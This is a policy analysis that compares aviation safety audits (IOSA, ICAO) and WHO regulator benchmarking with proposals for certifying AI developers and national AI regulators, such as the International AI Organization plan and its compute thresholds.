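IATA has required its members to be on the IOSA registry since 2006, according to its *IOSA Risk-based Approach* (2022). But 94 of the 449 airlines on the registry in May 2026 weren't members, and many of them presumably registered for code-shares, charters and wet leases. An airline that code-shares risks its reputation on its partner's maintenance, and its regulator may want proof that it has checked the partner. The FAA uses IOSA when it approves foreign airlines to carry US airlines' codes. China's regulator includes IOSA in its guidance on auditing foreign code-share partners, and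 the EU accepts it as one way to meet its code-share rules.

EASA also considers IOSA results when deciding whether to authorize a foreign airline to fly to the EU, and some European authorities use them to decide how often to inspect an airline. IATA has agreements with 31 aviation authorities, including Germany's and Mozambique's, that acknowledge IOSA's benefits.

IATA registration still doesn't give an airline legal permission to fly. An airline needs an operating certificate from its own government before it can apply for registration, and IATA suspends the registration if the government suspends the certificate. IATA can't ground an aircraft, and a government can refuse entry to a registered airline.

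ICAO's audits can establish that a country has too few inspectors, but not whether a particular airline trains its pilots properly. IOSA audits individual airlines, so it can identify a bad airline under a good regulator or a good airline under a bad one. This second use helps an airline like Angola's TAAG, which had to persuade the European Commission that it was safer than its regulator's record suggested.

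A government can't count on seeing the evidence, however. The public registry tells passengers only that an airline passed. Each audit report belongs to the airline, and IATA releases it to other parties only with the airline's permission and under a non-disclosure agreement. IATA also refuses access to a party whose country's laws might require the report to be made public. The airline can give a copy to its own regulator where the law requires it. But confidentiality may make employees franker with the auditors.

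### Do registered airlines have fewer accidents?

They do, by a wide margin. The figures come from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026):

| | Registered airlines | Unregistered airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 2025 | 30 | 21 |
| Accidents per million flights, 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | 0.92 | 2.40 |

Registered airlines had more accidents in total because they made nearly four-fifths of the flights.

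The two groups of airlines differ in too many other ways for this record to show that "the implementation of global standards improves safety", as the fact sheet says it does. A well-run airline has less to fear from an audit and is more likely to want foreign partners, so it has more reason to register. It may also come from a country with a competent regulator, which would have kept it fairly safe anyway. Unregistered airlines mainly fly turboprops, which are more accident-prone than jets.

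IATA's own breakdowns help test these explanations, although most compare IATA members with other airlines rather than registered airlines with unregistered ones. Aircraft type explains only part of the difference. Over the five years to 2025, members had 1.16 turboprop accidents per million flights, against 3.70 worldwide. The gap for jets was much smaller, at 0.78 against 0.98.

Geography doesn't explain the whole difference either. In 2025, African members had 1.60 accidents per million flights and African non-members had 22.62, though this comparison rests on only seven accidents, and African regulators vary a good deal. In the Asia-Pacific region, non-members did better than members, with 0.50 accidents per million flights against 1.08.

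Airlines that registered without joining IATA had a much higher accident rate in 2025 than IATA's members. Registered airlines had 30 accidents that year and IATA's members had 21, which leaves about nine for registered airlines outside IATA (nearly all members are registered). IATA's accident rates imply that this group made only about 1.5 million flights, so it had roughly six accidents per million, more than twice the rate of airlines that had never passed the audit or had let their registration lapse. Nine accidents are too few for firm conclusions, and the same group had about one in 2024. But if the audit itself accounted for most of the difference between registered and unregistered airlines, this group's rate in 2025 should have been closer to that of IATA's members. The low average rate for registered airlines may be due in large part to the large international carriers that belong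 to IATA.

Deaths are an even less reliable guide. According to the fact sheet, registered airlines had no fatal accidents in 2023. But in 2024 the unregistered airlines' "fatality risk", which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, was zero per million flights, compared with 0.08 for IATA's members. In 2025 the unregistered airlines' figure rose to 0.45.

A better test would follow the same airlines before and after they registered, and compare them with similar airlines that didn't register. IOSA very likely has some effect, since it makes airlines correct the faults auditors find, but the size of that effect is unknown.

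### Registered airlines that crashed

Air India was an IATA member when its Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. IATA put the crash in a category it uses mostly for accidents with too little information to classify, so it is not yet clear whether an audit could have found anything wrong. Ethiopian Airlines was also a member when its 737 MAX crashed in 2019, but IOSA covers how an airline operates its aircraft, not how the manufacturer designed them.

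These crashes show why a regulator shouldn't treat registration as a substitute for its own inspections. They don't discredit the audit, because an airline can meet every standard when it is audited and make a fatal mistake a year later.

### The auditor's conflict of interest

IATA has sensible rules for individual auditors. Auditors can't audit an airline if they have advised it in the past two years, have a financial interest in it, or have a close relative who works there. They also can't sell advice to an airline they audit until IATA has granted or renewed its registration. An airline can reject one member of the audit team without giving a reason, but it can't choose the team.

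The conflict within IATA is harder to remove. IATA lobbies for airlines, writes the standards, collects the audit fee, employs the auditors and decides who passes. If it removes a member from the registry, it also loses that member. IATA calls airlines "customers" in its manual and expects auditors to improve in response to the airlines' feedback, which is slightly uncomfortable for an inspector. A separate quality assurance team checks the audits, but it also works for IATA.

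Two things limit this. Airlines rely on each other's registrations, so a lax audit could put an IATA member's own passengers on a dangerous partner's plane. IATA also has hundreds of paying airlines, so it can risk offending one of them.

### What AI has instead

AI companies already let some outsiders test their models. METR, an American non-profit, and Apollo Research, a British group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, have tested frontier models before release. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This creates less of a conflict of interest than IOSA's arrangement. But the developer still decides how much access to give, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish.

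These groups mostly test products, whereas IOSA audits examine a firm. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. An auditor examining the developer would check who can copy the model's parameters, whether employees reported a failed test, and whether anybody had the authority to delay the release. A company whose model is harmless this year could still be poorly equipped to notice if its next one is dangerous.

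Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could examine both. They would work inside the company for months, compared with about a week for IOSA's auditors. They would have access to training records and staff, and could see models that the developer uses internally but hasn't released. But people who spend months in a company may come to share its view of what is safe, and they are of little use to the public if they need the company's permission to report what they find. An embedded evaluator should at least be free to take a serious concern to the regulator.

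Two state measures include parts of what IOSA has. Illinois's SB 315 contains an audit requirement, which matters because developers with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer for an audit. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 provided for a state agency to enrol AI auditors, list them publicly and take reports of misconduct by them, but enrolment isn't proof of competence. By contrast, a candidate IOSA auditor normally needs at least ten previous aviation audits and several years in the industry, and must then pass a course and work under supervision. IATA re-evaluates auditors at least every two years.

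A register of auditors also doesn't show customers which developers have passed. IATA keeps a list of approved auditors too, but airlines and regulators consult its list of registered airlines, which includes expiry dates and notes on any airlines IATA has suspended. AI has no such shared list, so a buyer comparing two developers has to read each company's own documents and whatever its evaluators were allowed to publish.

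The lack of a detailed standard is a bigger obstacle. IATA could base its checklist on ICAO's annexes, which governments had been revising for more than fifty years. AI has some general standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI systems but doesn't specify how much help with making a biological weapon is too much, or which tests would measure it. Without agreed limits and tests, an auditor may have to judge each developer against its own safety policy, which would make the audit easiest to pass for the company that promises least.

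Conflicts of interest could also be worse than in aviation. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one of them may lose a large share of its work or access. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. The regulator should also have a right to see the full report, which aviation regulators often lack with IOSA.

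Even a good audit needs somebody to insist on it. Airlines insist on audits of their partners because they put their own names on those partners' flights. The nearest equivalents in AI are cloud companies that host other developers' models and software firms that build products on them. They could refuse to deal with an unaudited developer, as many businesses already refuse software suppliers that haven't passed a security audit. But while an airline can usually find another partner, a software firm that needs the most capable model may have only two or three possible suppliers, and it would be reluctant to reject one over a missing audit.

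## How would an international AI organization certify states?

The most complete plan for certifying national AI regulators is the International AI Organization (IAIO), which Trager and eleven co-authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft proposed in 2023. It would combine ICAO's work with something like the FAA's ratings. The IAIO would set minimum standards, examine whether a state's laws and its capacity to enforce them meet those standards, and certify the states that pass. Participating states would restrict trade in AI with uncertified states.

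Suppose Brazil wants a certificate. It passes a law that requires AI developers to hold licences, and gives an agency the staff and powers to grant, refuse and withdraw them. IAIO assessors read the law and look for evidence that the agency can enforce it. If Brazil passes, its companies can sell AI products in every participating country. If it fails, those countries close their markets to Brazilian AI and may stop selling Brazil specialised chips. Passing wouldn't guarantee a supply of chips, because exporting governments also have geopolitical reasons for refusing.

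The IAIO would not ban anything itself. Every restriction would come from the law of the importing or exporting state, as in aviation, so the authors think governments could set up the IAIO without a treaty granting it special powers. They leave out military AI because arms control is slow and often fails, though they hope that methods of monitoring civilian AI would later be useful for military AI.

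### Three sample licences

Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards to negotiation, but they sketch one version in which a certified state must run three kinds of licence:

| Who needs a licence | Sample threshold | What the regulator would require |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, for each frontier model | More than $10^{24}$ operations in training | Advance information on training methods, data and hardware; a risk assessment by the developer or a third party; controls on access, copying and modification after release |
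| An AI company | Trains models above some amount of computing (no figure given) | Secure systems; adherence to guidance on sharing models; a record of obeying earlier rules |
| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Accounts of all chips bought; strong cybersecurity; reports on customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes |

The "operations" are floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that a computer performs while training a model.

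The licences reinforce each other. A developer that ignored the regulator would still need chips, and licensed data centres would have to turn it away. The regulator could also compare the hardware that a developer declared with the data centre's own records. Trager and colleagues go further and assume, optimistically, that regulators could verify by technical means that a project ran on the declared hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough, including cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. For now, a regulator would have to rely mostly on records and inspections.

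A developer might also split a training run among several data centres with 900 chips each. The paper therefore suggests that regulators could measure a centre's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and consider how close centres are to each other and how fast their connections are. It also proposes new legal liability for harm, since American law often makes it hard for victims even to bring a case.

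### How the compute threshold has dated

The IAIO sample threshold of $10^{24}$ operations was already low in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, at $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 20 times the threshold. He describes the thresholds that governments later adopted as all around $10^{26}$. That is imprecise, because the EU's AI Act uses $10^{25}$ for its strictest category of general-purpose models, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American order containing the higher figure. Still, the two figures are 10 and 100 times the sample threshold. Belfield thinks a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, or 200,000 times the sample threshold, is possible by 2030.

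The chip threshold has dated too. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, then a data centre with 1,000 chips reaches the model threshold in about a month:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

The two sample figures were therefore reasonably consistent with each other. But the same data centre would need about 19 months to train GPT-4, and nearly eight years to reach $10^{26}$. A state that raised the model threshold to $10^{26}$ without also raising the data-centre threshold would license many data centres that couldn't realistically train a frontier model, although they could run copies of one.

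The thresholds are hard to update because there are good reasons to move them in both directions. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few companies. Trager and colleagues want regulators to adjust it for better algorithms, which may mean lowering it. If a new technique cuts the computing needed for some dangerous ability by a factor of ten, a regulator worried about that ability should lower the threshold from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$. No single threshold can keep the group of licensed developers small and also cover every model with a given ability. A threshold will also miss a developer who adds a dangerous ability to somebody else's finished model with very little extra training.

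A compute threshold is more useful as a trigger for regulatory review than as a definition of danger. Regulators can apply it before training starts, but they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. The IAIO would need to revise the threshold quickly, however. ICAO takes about two years to adopt a typical standard, and at the pace Belfield projects, the largest training runs would grow more than tenfold in that time. The founders should therefore put the number in an annex with a fixed review date rather than in the agreement itself.

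### Enforcement as a condition of certification

A government that lets in airlines overseen by a bad regulator doesn't lose its own good standing with ICAO. The United States and the EU do much of the enforcement by keeping such airlines out, and other countries can leave it to them. An AI regime would have the same problem, because every state might want a country with lax rules to be punished but prefer that another state give up the trade.

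Trager and colleagues address this with a stronger version of their plan. After some lead time, a state couldn't be certified unless its own law restricted trade with uncertified states. If the IAIO then withdrew another country's certificate, Brazil's restrictions would apply without any minister having to propose them. A minister who wanted to keep trading would have to get the law changed, and Brazil could lose its own certificate as a result. Trager and colleagues report that a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of maritime regulation.

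However, the politics would move to the IAIO's decision about the certificate, because every board member would know what a withdrawal would trigger. ICAO's Council has been very reluctant to condemn members for poor oversight, even though its condemnation triggers no automatic ban. The IAIO's board might be tempted to leave a large state certified despite serious failings. Certificates that expired unless the board renewed them would reduce that temptation somewhat, because the board could no longer keep a state certified by doing nothing.

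The clause also makes the regime more fragile. The paper warns that if a key state left, others might follow until the strong version either collapsed entirely or gave way to the weak one, in which each government chooses whether to restrict trade.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Five certified states, A to E, have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the world's AI market, and each cares only about how much of the foreign market it can reach. Certified states can't trade with uncertified ones. When A leaves, the others have to choose between A and the rest of the group:

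| State | Its own share | Foreign market if it stays | Foreign market if it follows A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| E | 5% | 55% | 40% |

At first, only B gains by leaving. Once B has left, C can reach 15 per cent of the market by staying and 70 per cent by leaving, and D and E face nearly the same choice. The whole group breaks up, although three of its four remaining members initially wanted to stay. If E had left first, nobody would have followed.

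A loses access to 60 per cent of the market when it leaves, so it would leave only if it expected other states to leave too or had some stronger reason, such as refusing to let foreigners judge its regulator. Real governments also care about safety and alliances, which might hold the group together. Under the weaker version, C, D and E could keep trading with A without losing their certificates. The regime would survive, but A would lose little by leaving.

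### Monitoring companies on a state's behalf

A country with two or three AI companies may never justify a team that can test a frontier model. Trager and colleagues would therefore let such a state ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. IAIO specialists would do the technical examination, and the state would keep the legal power to punish a company that broke the rules. The state would save the cost of building an agency, retraining its staff whenever the standards changed, and protecting its files from hackers.

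An outside inspector may also be more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's regular checks, which people trust more than a notice from the building's owner saying he has inspected the lift himself.

As with the pooled inspectors of the eastern Caribbean, the state would still have to act on what the monitors found. A state with no technical staff of its own might struggle to defend a penalty if the company's experts disputed the finding.

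Dependence on outsiders also has a longer-term drawback. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues that a government can't make meaningful decisions about AI if it relies entirely on developers or on assessments made elsewhere. For example, a researcher in Nairobi may notice problems with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. Komaitis is criticizing the idea of a single global institution rather than this service, but a state that hired IAIO monitors indefinitely would have the weakness he describes. The IAIO would also help states build their own regulators, and small states would probably do best to use the monitors while training local staff.

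The monitoring service would also give the IAIO a conflict of interest. It would have to certify states whose companies it had monitored, and a harsh verdict on one of those states might reflect badly on its monitors. The plan puts certification and monitoring in separate parts of the organization, with staff who could serve limited terms, but both parts would still answer to the same governing body.

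### The firewall

Trager and colleagues prefer certifying states to inspecting laboratories largely to protect developers' secrets. An evaluator may need to know how a developer trained a frontier model, what data it used and how the model works internally. A rival company or a hostile government could use this information to build a similar model. Some scholars believe states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how. Under the IAIO plan, only the developer's home regulator would see these secrets, and it would act as a "firewall" between the laboratory and the international organization.

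The standards could still reveal some secrets. Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. The IAIO ought to lower its threshold, but the United States won't want to explain why. Under one proposal, the IAIO could consider a state's recommendation without the technical reasons behind it. But other states might reasonably suspect the United States of inventing a rule that suited its own companies. The IAIO might instead estimate the improvement from a model's test scores and the computing power used to train it, without learning the algorithm.

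Another precedent is the IAEA, which began to consider information from national intelligence services after the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. It limited access to this information to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, punished leaks, and kept its own means of checking what governments told it. Trager and colleagues expect similar rules to help the IAIO but not to fully solve the problem.

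A more basic objection to the firewall is that an auditor can't judge a regulator without seeing some of what the regulator saw. If a regulator approved a model after concluding that it wouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor outside the firewall could confirm that the regulator had a procedure, that qualified people ran the tests, and that a senior official signed the decision. But she couldn't tell whether the tests were demanding enough or whether the results justified the approval, so she could miss a mistake like the FAA's over the 737 MAX. An AI auditor who saw no case files would know less about a regulator than ICAO's auditors do, since they can at least read inspectors' reports on airlines.

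The objection is sound, but an auditor can still detect a very bad regulator without seeing any trade secrets, for example one that has no engineers or has never refused a licence. Once a model is on sale, she can also have it tested independently and compare the results with the regulator's conclusions. These methods don't work for models that a company uses only internally, and they can't show whether a model's parameters, which determine its behaviour, are protected from theft. To judge the regulator's work in these areas, she would have to read a sample of confidential files, perhaps at the regulator's office and under rules like the IAEA's.

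The countries with the most advanced laboratories would have the strongest reasons to refuse an auditor access to data about their models. Technology might one day let the auditor confirm a fact about a model without seeing the underlying data, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this kind of verification among the tools that aren't ready. If those countries do refuse, their certificates will show that they have suitable institutions but give much less evidence of whether those institutions make good decisions.

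The monitoring service would bypass the firewall, since IAIO staff would examine companies directly. This matters less in countries without frontier laboratories, which are the most likely to use the service. The authors expect countries that have such laboratories to do this monitoring themselves. They also allow that a leading state might assess foreign regulators itself, as the FAA does, if it has safety knowledge that it won't share. But an IAIO certificate would be worth less if the largest markets also insisted on their own assessments.

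### What the plan borrows from shipping and finance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits member states but can't punish them. Other states can refuse ships from a non-compliant country or detain them in port. Ships from compliant countries may also face costly inspections and delays if they have dealt with a non-compliant country's ports. Trager and colleagues would likewise let states exclude goods from any country if uncertified AI had entered the goods' supply chain.

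The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, provides a model for judging results as well as laws. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted the FATF's 40 recommendations and measure it against 11 "immediate outcomes". An AI assessor might similarly check whether developers fix the dangers that a regulator identifies. The FATF names countries with weak systems on a "grey" or a "black" list. The IAIO would instead name the countries that had passed, which would put the burden of proof on the state.

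The paper reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented. An IAIO could likewise certify more and more states without a clear measure of whether AI had become safer.

### Who would run the IAIO, and who would start it?

The IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. ICAO and the IAEA benefit because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to prevent air crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons. Those countries' interests in AI regulation are further apart, so members of a UN agency might find it hard to agree on anything. A private body could move faster but would have less legitimacy, a complaint governments often make about ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates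 internet domain names. Trager and colleagues leave the choice open in their discussion, although their outline of the regime describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit.

The board's membership matters at least as much. The IAEA reserves seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could do the same for AI, and its board would change as other countries caught up. Reserved seats would give the leading states a reason to join, but also influence over the body that judges their regulators, so they should not be allowed to vote on their own certificates. The proposal would also give seats to less advanced states, technical experts and civil society.

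Trager and colleagues recommend a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the IAIO's structure within six months. A smaller group could begin in the meantime, and in their shorter summary they suggest starting with "just a few major players". Friendly governments would agree sooner and share more technical information. A small group might also put pressure on the wider negotiations, because countries that held out could find that others had written the rules without them. But excluded countries could reasonably call it a club that protected its members' companies, and might be less willing to follow its standards.

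Choosing the founders would be awkward. The leaders who called for an international institution in September 2026 included the president of the European Commission, who represents a very large market. But Hindustan Times noted that Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the original signatories. Such a group could close its markets to uncertified AI but would have little direct authority over the companies that build the most capable models.

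There may also be too few regulators to certify. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI countries would soon have some form of licensing. In July 2026, the American government was still deciding what kind of regulator to create, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Other countries weren't much further ahead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that where public authorities assess models themselves, they do so after release and without imposing a duty on the developer. The survey found eleven provisions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, of which only six apply before release. Five of those six are in EU instruments, and the other is in a voluntary framework from Singapore. If the IAIO had required compulsory licensing from its first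 day, the EU might have been the only one of these jurisdictions with much chance of passing. A first standard would have to require less, or give states several years to meet it.

### What later proposals would change

Belfield's proposal is the closest to the IAIO. His International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them itself. It would start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised and whether independent tests supported their claims. Remote monitoring and visits to data centres would come later. The agency would also certify national systems of regulation, and states without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield regards the difference between monitoring projects and certifying jurisdictions as a matter of degree.

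This would largely answer the objection about what auditors can see, because the agency would collect its own evidence. It would also expose more of the secrets that the firewall is meant to protect. Belfield's plan depends heavily on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of scarce chips. He concedes that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

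*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes a narrower proposal, equivalent to the IAIO's data-centre licence without the other two. Drawing partly on the FATF, a group of states would agree on standards for overseeing companies that rent out computing power, and would make access to the most advanced chips depend on meeting them. According to the paper, customers might move to places with looser rules if a single country acted alone. States could probably agree on such standards more easily than on what makes a model safe, but the standards would do little about models already trained.

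The American standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would test models instead of judging foreign regulators. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the tests would cover frontier models from any country, but not start-ups or academic projects. Americans would get direct evidence about each model instead of trusting a foreign government. But if Europe, India and Japan did the same, a developer would face four sets of tests for one product. Recognizing foreign regulators is supposed to prevent this duplication. TechCentral adds that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

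Private certifiers could reduce that duplication. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited third parties certify AI systems and that countries recognise each other's certificates. Two networks, IAF and ILAC, already support this kind of mutual recognition for certifiers and laboratories in other fields. Governments wouldn't have to judge each other, which would make agreement easier. But a private certifier can only refuse a certificate, so somebody with legal powers would still have to stop a developer that releases its model without one.

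*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also uses membership of these networks as one indicator when it grades countries on cross-border cooperation. Its evidence on cooperation comes from public searches. Researchers can therefore grade states without permission or access to secrets, but they will mostly learn what rules and agreements a country has announced.

Komaitis would start with expertise, by having countries build their own evaluation institutes and connect them through common methods, secure ways to share information, and accreditation to show which institutes can safely handle frontier models. His example is the network of emergency teams that formed after a malicious program, the Morris worm, disrupted the internet in 1988. Those teams exchange warnings through a forum founded in 1990, and none of them is in charge of the others. The institutes would supply the skilled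 people that the IAIO plan assumes will be available. His proposal has no penalty for states that neglect their duties, so it could support a certification scheme more easily than replace one.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that the debate should focus less on which institution to copy and more on which functions AI needs: managing severe risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many scholars think it inappropriate to copy any one institution, and that several would combine parts of ICAO, the IAEA and other bodies. An IAIO could set standards and certify states, and leave scientific assessment to a separate panel. But if several organizations judged the same regulators, a state that failed one assessment could point to another that it had passed.

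## How could a national AI regulator be judged competent and independent?

A certificate is useful only if two assessors examining the same regulator would reach roughly the same verdict. They therefore need to judge it on facts they can check rather than on their impression of how capable and honest its officials are.

### Signs of competence

A regulator's legal powers are the easiest thing to check because they are written in law. A competent regulator can demand a model before release, see the developer's test results, enter the developer's premises, order changes and block the release. Without such powers, it depends on the developer's goodwill, as private evaluators do now.

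Staff are harder to judge, since counting engineers doesn't show much about what they can do. An assessor could ask which frontier models the regulator's staff have tested, what they found, and how many have since left for industry. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource, and that they increasingly work for private companies. The regulator's staff also need enough computing power to run a large model many times, and a secure place to do it, because a body with early access to every frontier laboratory's models would be "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets".

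The regulator's records should then show how its staff have used these powers and skills. An assessor can count inspections, read a sample of the files, and follow each violation from discovery to correction. If a regulator reports no violations, the companies it supervises may be very careful, or its inspectors may be missing problems. One way to check is to give the regulator's testers a model with a planted fault, much as laboratories check their accuracy on samples of known composition.

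### Signs of independence

A regulator has to be independent of the companies it oversees and, to some extent, of the government that created it. An assessor can look up who appoints its head, who can dismiss the head and on what grounds, who sets the budget, and whether a few companies pay most of it. Conflict-of-interest rules should cover officials' shareholdings, past employers and later jobs. Restricting later jobs is especially awkward in AI, because a regulator that bans its testers from joining a laboratory afterwards may find it hard to recruit any.

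An assessor would find it hardest to judge whether the regulator could stop a company that the government regards as a national asset. Having the legal power to do so isn't enough, because officials may not use it if they expect the minister to intervene. A past decision against such a company would be much better evidence, but a new regulator may not have made one. The assessor could then look for smaller signs, such as whether the regulator has delayed a release or published a finding that embarrassed the government.

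Article 70 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of these criteria into law. Each member state must designate authorities to supervise the AI market and oversee the bodies that certify high-risk systems. These authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias", and must have adequate money, equipment and cybersecurity. They also need enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, fundamental rights and safety risks. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the European Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate.

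An auditor could use much of this, but Article 70 sets no minimum number of experts and no rule on dismissal. EU data protection law is stricter on dismissal, allowing a government to remove a member of a data protection authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Article 70 also doesn't apply to the AI Office, the most important supervisor of frontier AI in Europe, because the Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and not a national authority.

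In September 2026, the United States had no federal AI regulator but several competing designs for one. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency was in place, and Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury favoured an industry body under a Treasury official, like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. In the version Demis Hassabis published in July, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities.

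The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that none of these bodies could be independent of the president. He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, as meaning that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that the president can fire the officials who run those agencies.

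If he is right, the United States would fail an international standard that protected regulators from dismissal, however well its regulator worked. Aviation has no such standard. The FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation, the president can dismiss its head, and the United States still scores well in ICAO's audits. But a president probably has more reason to interfere over a powerful AI model than over an airline's maintenance records. A reasonable compromise would let governments dismiss a regulator's head or overrule her decisions, but require them to publish their reasons each time.

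Industry funding could also compromise a regulator's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, a practice that damaged trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The Council's experts would let AI companies fund shared testing tools but would keep all industry money out of the process that defines "safe".

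Gadinis prefers to copy international accounting, where a private board writes the standards. Since 2001 its members have worked full-time, given up their ties to firms, and drawn salaries from a foundation they don't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who joins the board, but no other power over it. An assessor could check for each of these arrangements at a public regulator too. But the accounting board only writes standards, so an AI equivalent would need somebody else to stop a dangerous release.

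### ICAO's eight elements applied to AI

ICAO's critical elements provide a ready-made structure for an audit. The last column shows where an AI auditor would have an agreed international standard to use.

| ICAO element | What an AI regulator could show | Agreed AI standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Powers to obtain models and records, enter premises and block releases | None |
| 2. Regulations | Rules on which models need review and which tests they must pass | None; the EU and South Korea use different thresholds |
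| 3. Organization | A named authority with a secure budget and limits on political interference | None; Article 70 applies only in the EU |
| 4. Qualified staff | Testers who have shown that they can evaluate frontier models | None |
| 5. Technical guidance | Written test methods, computing power and secure facilities | Partial; some agreed practices for automated tests |
| 6. Licensing | Case files showing that the regulator checked the developer's claims before release | None |
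| 7. Surveillance | Checks on released models and on those a company uses only internally | None |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Faults found, deadlines set, corrections verified and penalties imposed | Partial; a proposed common format for incident reports |

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the work behind the two partial entries. In February 2026, a network of government evaluation institutes published its areas of agreement on automated testing. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has proposed common reporting fields for AI incidents.

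The EU and South Korea set different training thresholds for their strictest classes of model. The EU's is $10^{25}$, though a developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. South Korea's is $10^{26}$, and a model must also be state of the art and pass a test of severity before the rules for that class apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that a model between the two figures is in the EU's strictest class but not in Korea's. An auditor therefore couldn't count the lack of a Korean file on such a model as a failure.

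Rules on testing are even vaguer. Most provisions in that survey name a type of test but set no threshold or benchmark and don't define failure. Only two, from the EU and Britain, call for tests of how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which is the central question for biological weapons.

Auditing regulators against their own rules would favour those with the weakest rules, as with private audits of developers. If auditors used their own judgment instead, they would soon face the same complaints of bias that African airlines make about the EU Air Safety List. It would make sense for audits to begin with legislation and organization, because governments could agree on those requirements without first settling how to test a model.

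### How WHO grades medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) has benchmarked national medicines regulators since 1997, at first only for vaccines. Its method deals with some of the problems in ICAO's scoring. *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Baran Sillo and colleagues, 2020) describes how assessors examine the national system as a whole and eight regulatory functions, including the approval of new products, inspections, laboratory testing and the monitoring of side effects. They rate 268 items on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented".

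The regulator ends up at one of four maturity levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | An evolving system that partly performs the essential functions |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system, the minimum target for most countries |
| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement |

A regulator's overall level is the level of its weakest function. A regulator at level 3 in everything except laboratory testing, where it is at level 2, is rated level 2 overall. WHO (2019) also divides the detailed items into critical and non-critical ones, so a missing regulatory power need not count the same as disorganized files.

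WHO separates formal rules from performance by using different indicators for inputs, processes and outputs. For inspections, an input might be a budget and a team of trained inspectors, a process might be a yearly plan that the team follows, and an output might be the number of factories that corrected their faults. WHO's assessors can also watch the regulator's inspectors at work, in an "observed audit". WHO's benchmarking manual (2023) lists these audits, and field visits to see how a country monitors side effects, as further ways to measure performance.

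An observed audit would suit AI well. An assessor could spend a week watching a regulator's testers evaluate an open-weight model, to see how they choose tests and handle odd results. Because anyone can download such a model, no company would have to reveal secrets.

WHO's grades also have commercial consequences. WHO vets vaccines for purchase by UN agencies, and it accepts a vaccine only if the regulator overseeing it has reached an acceptable level. Aviation is therefore not the only field where market access can depend on the quality of a regulator.

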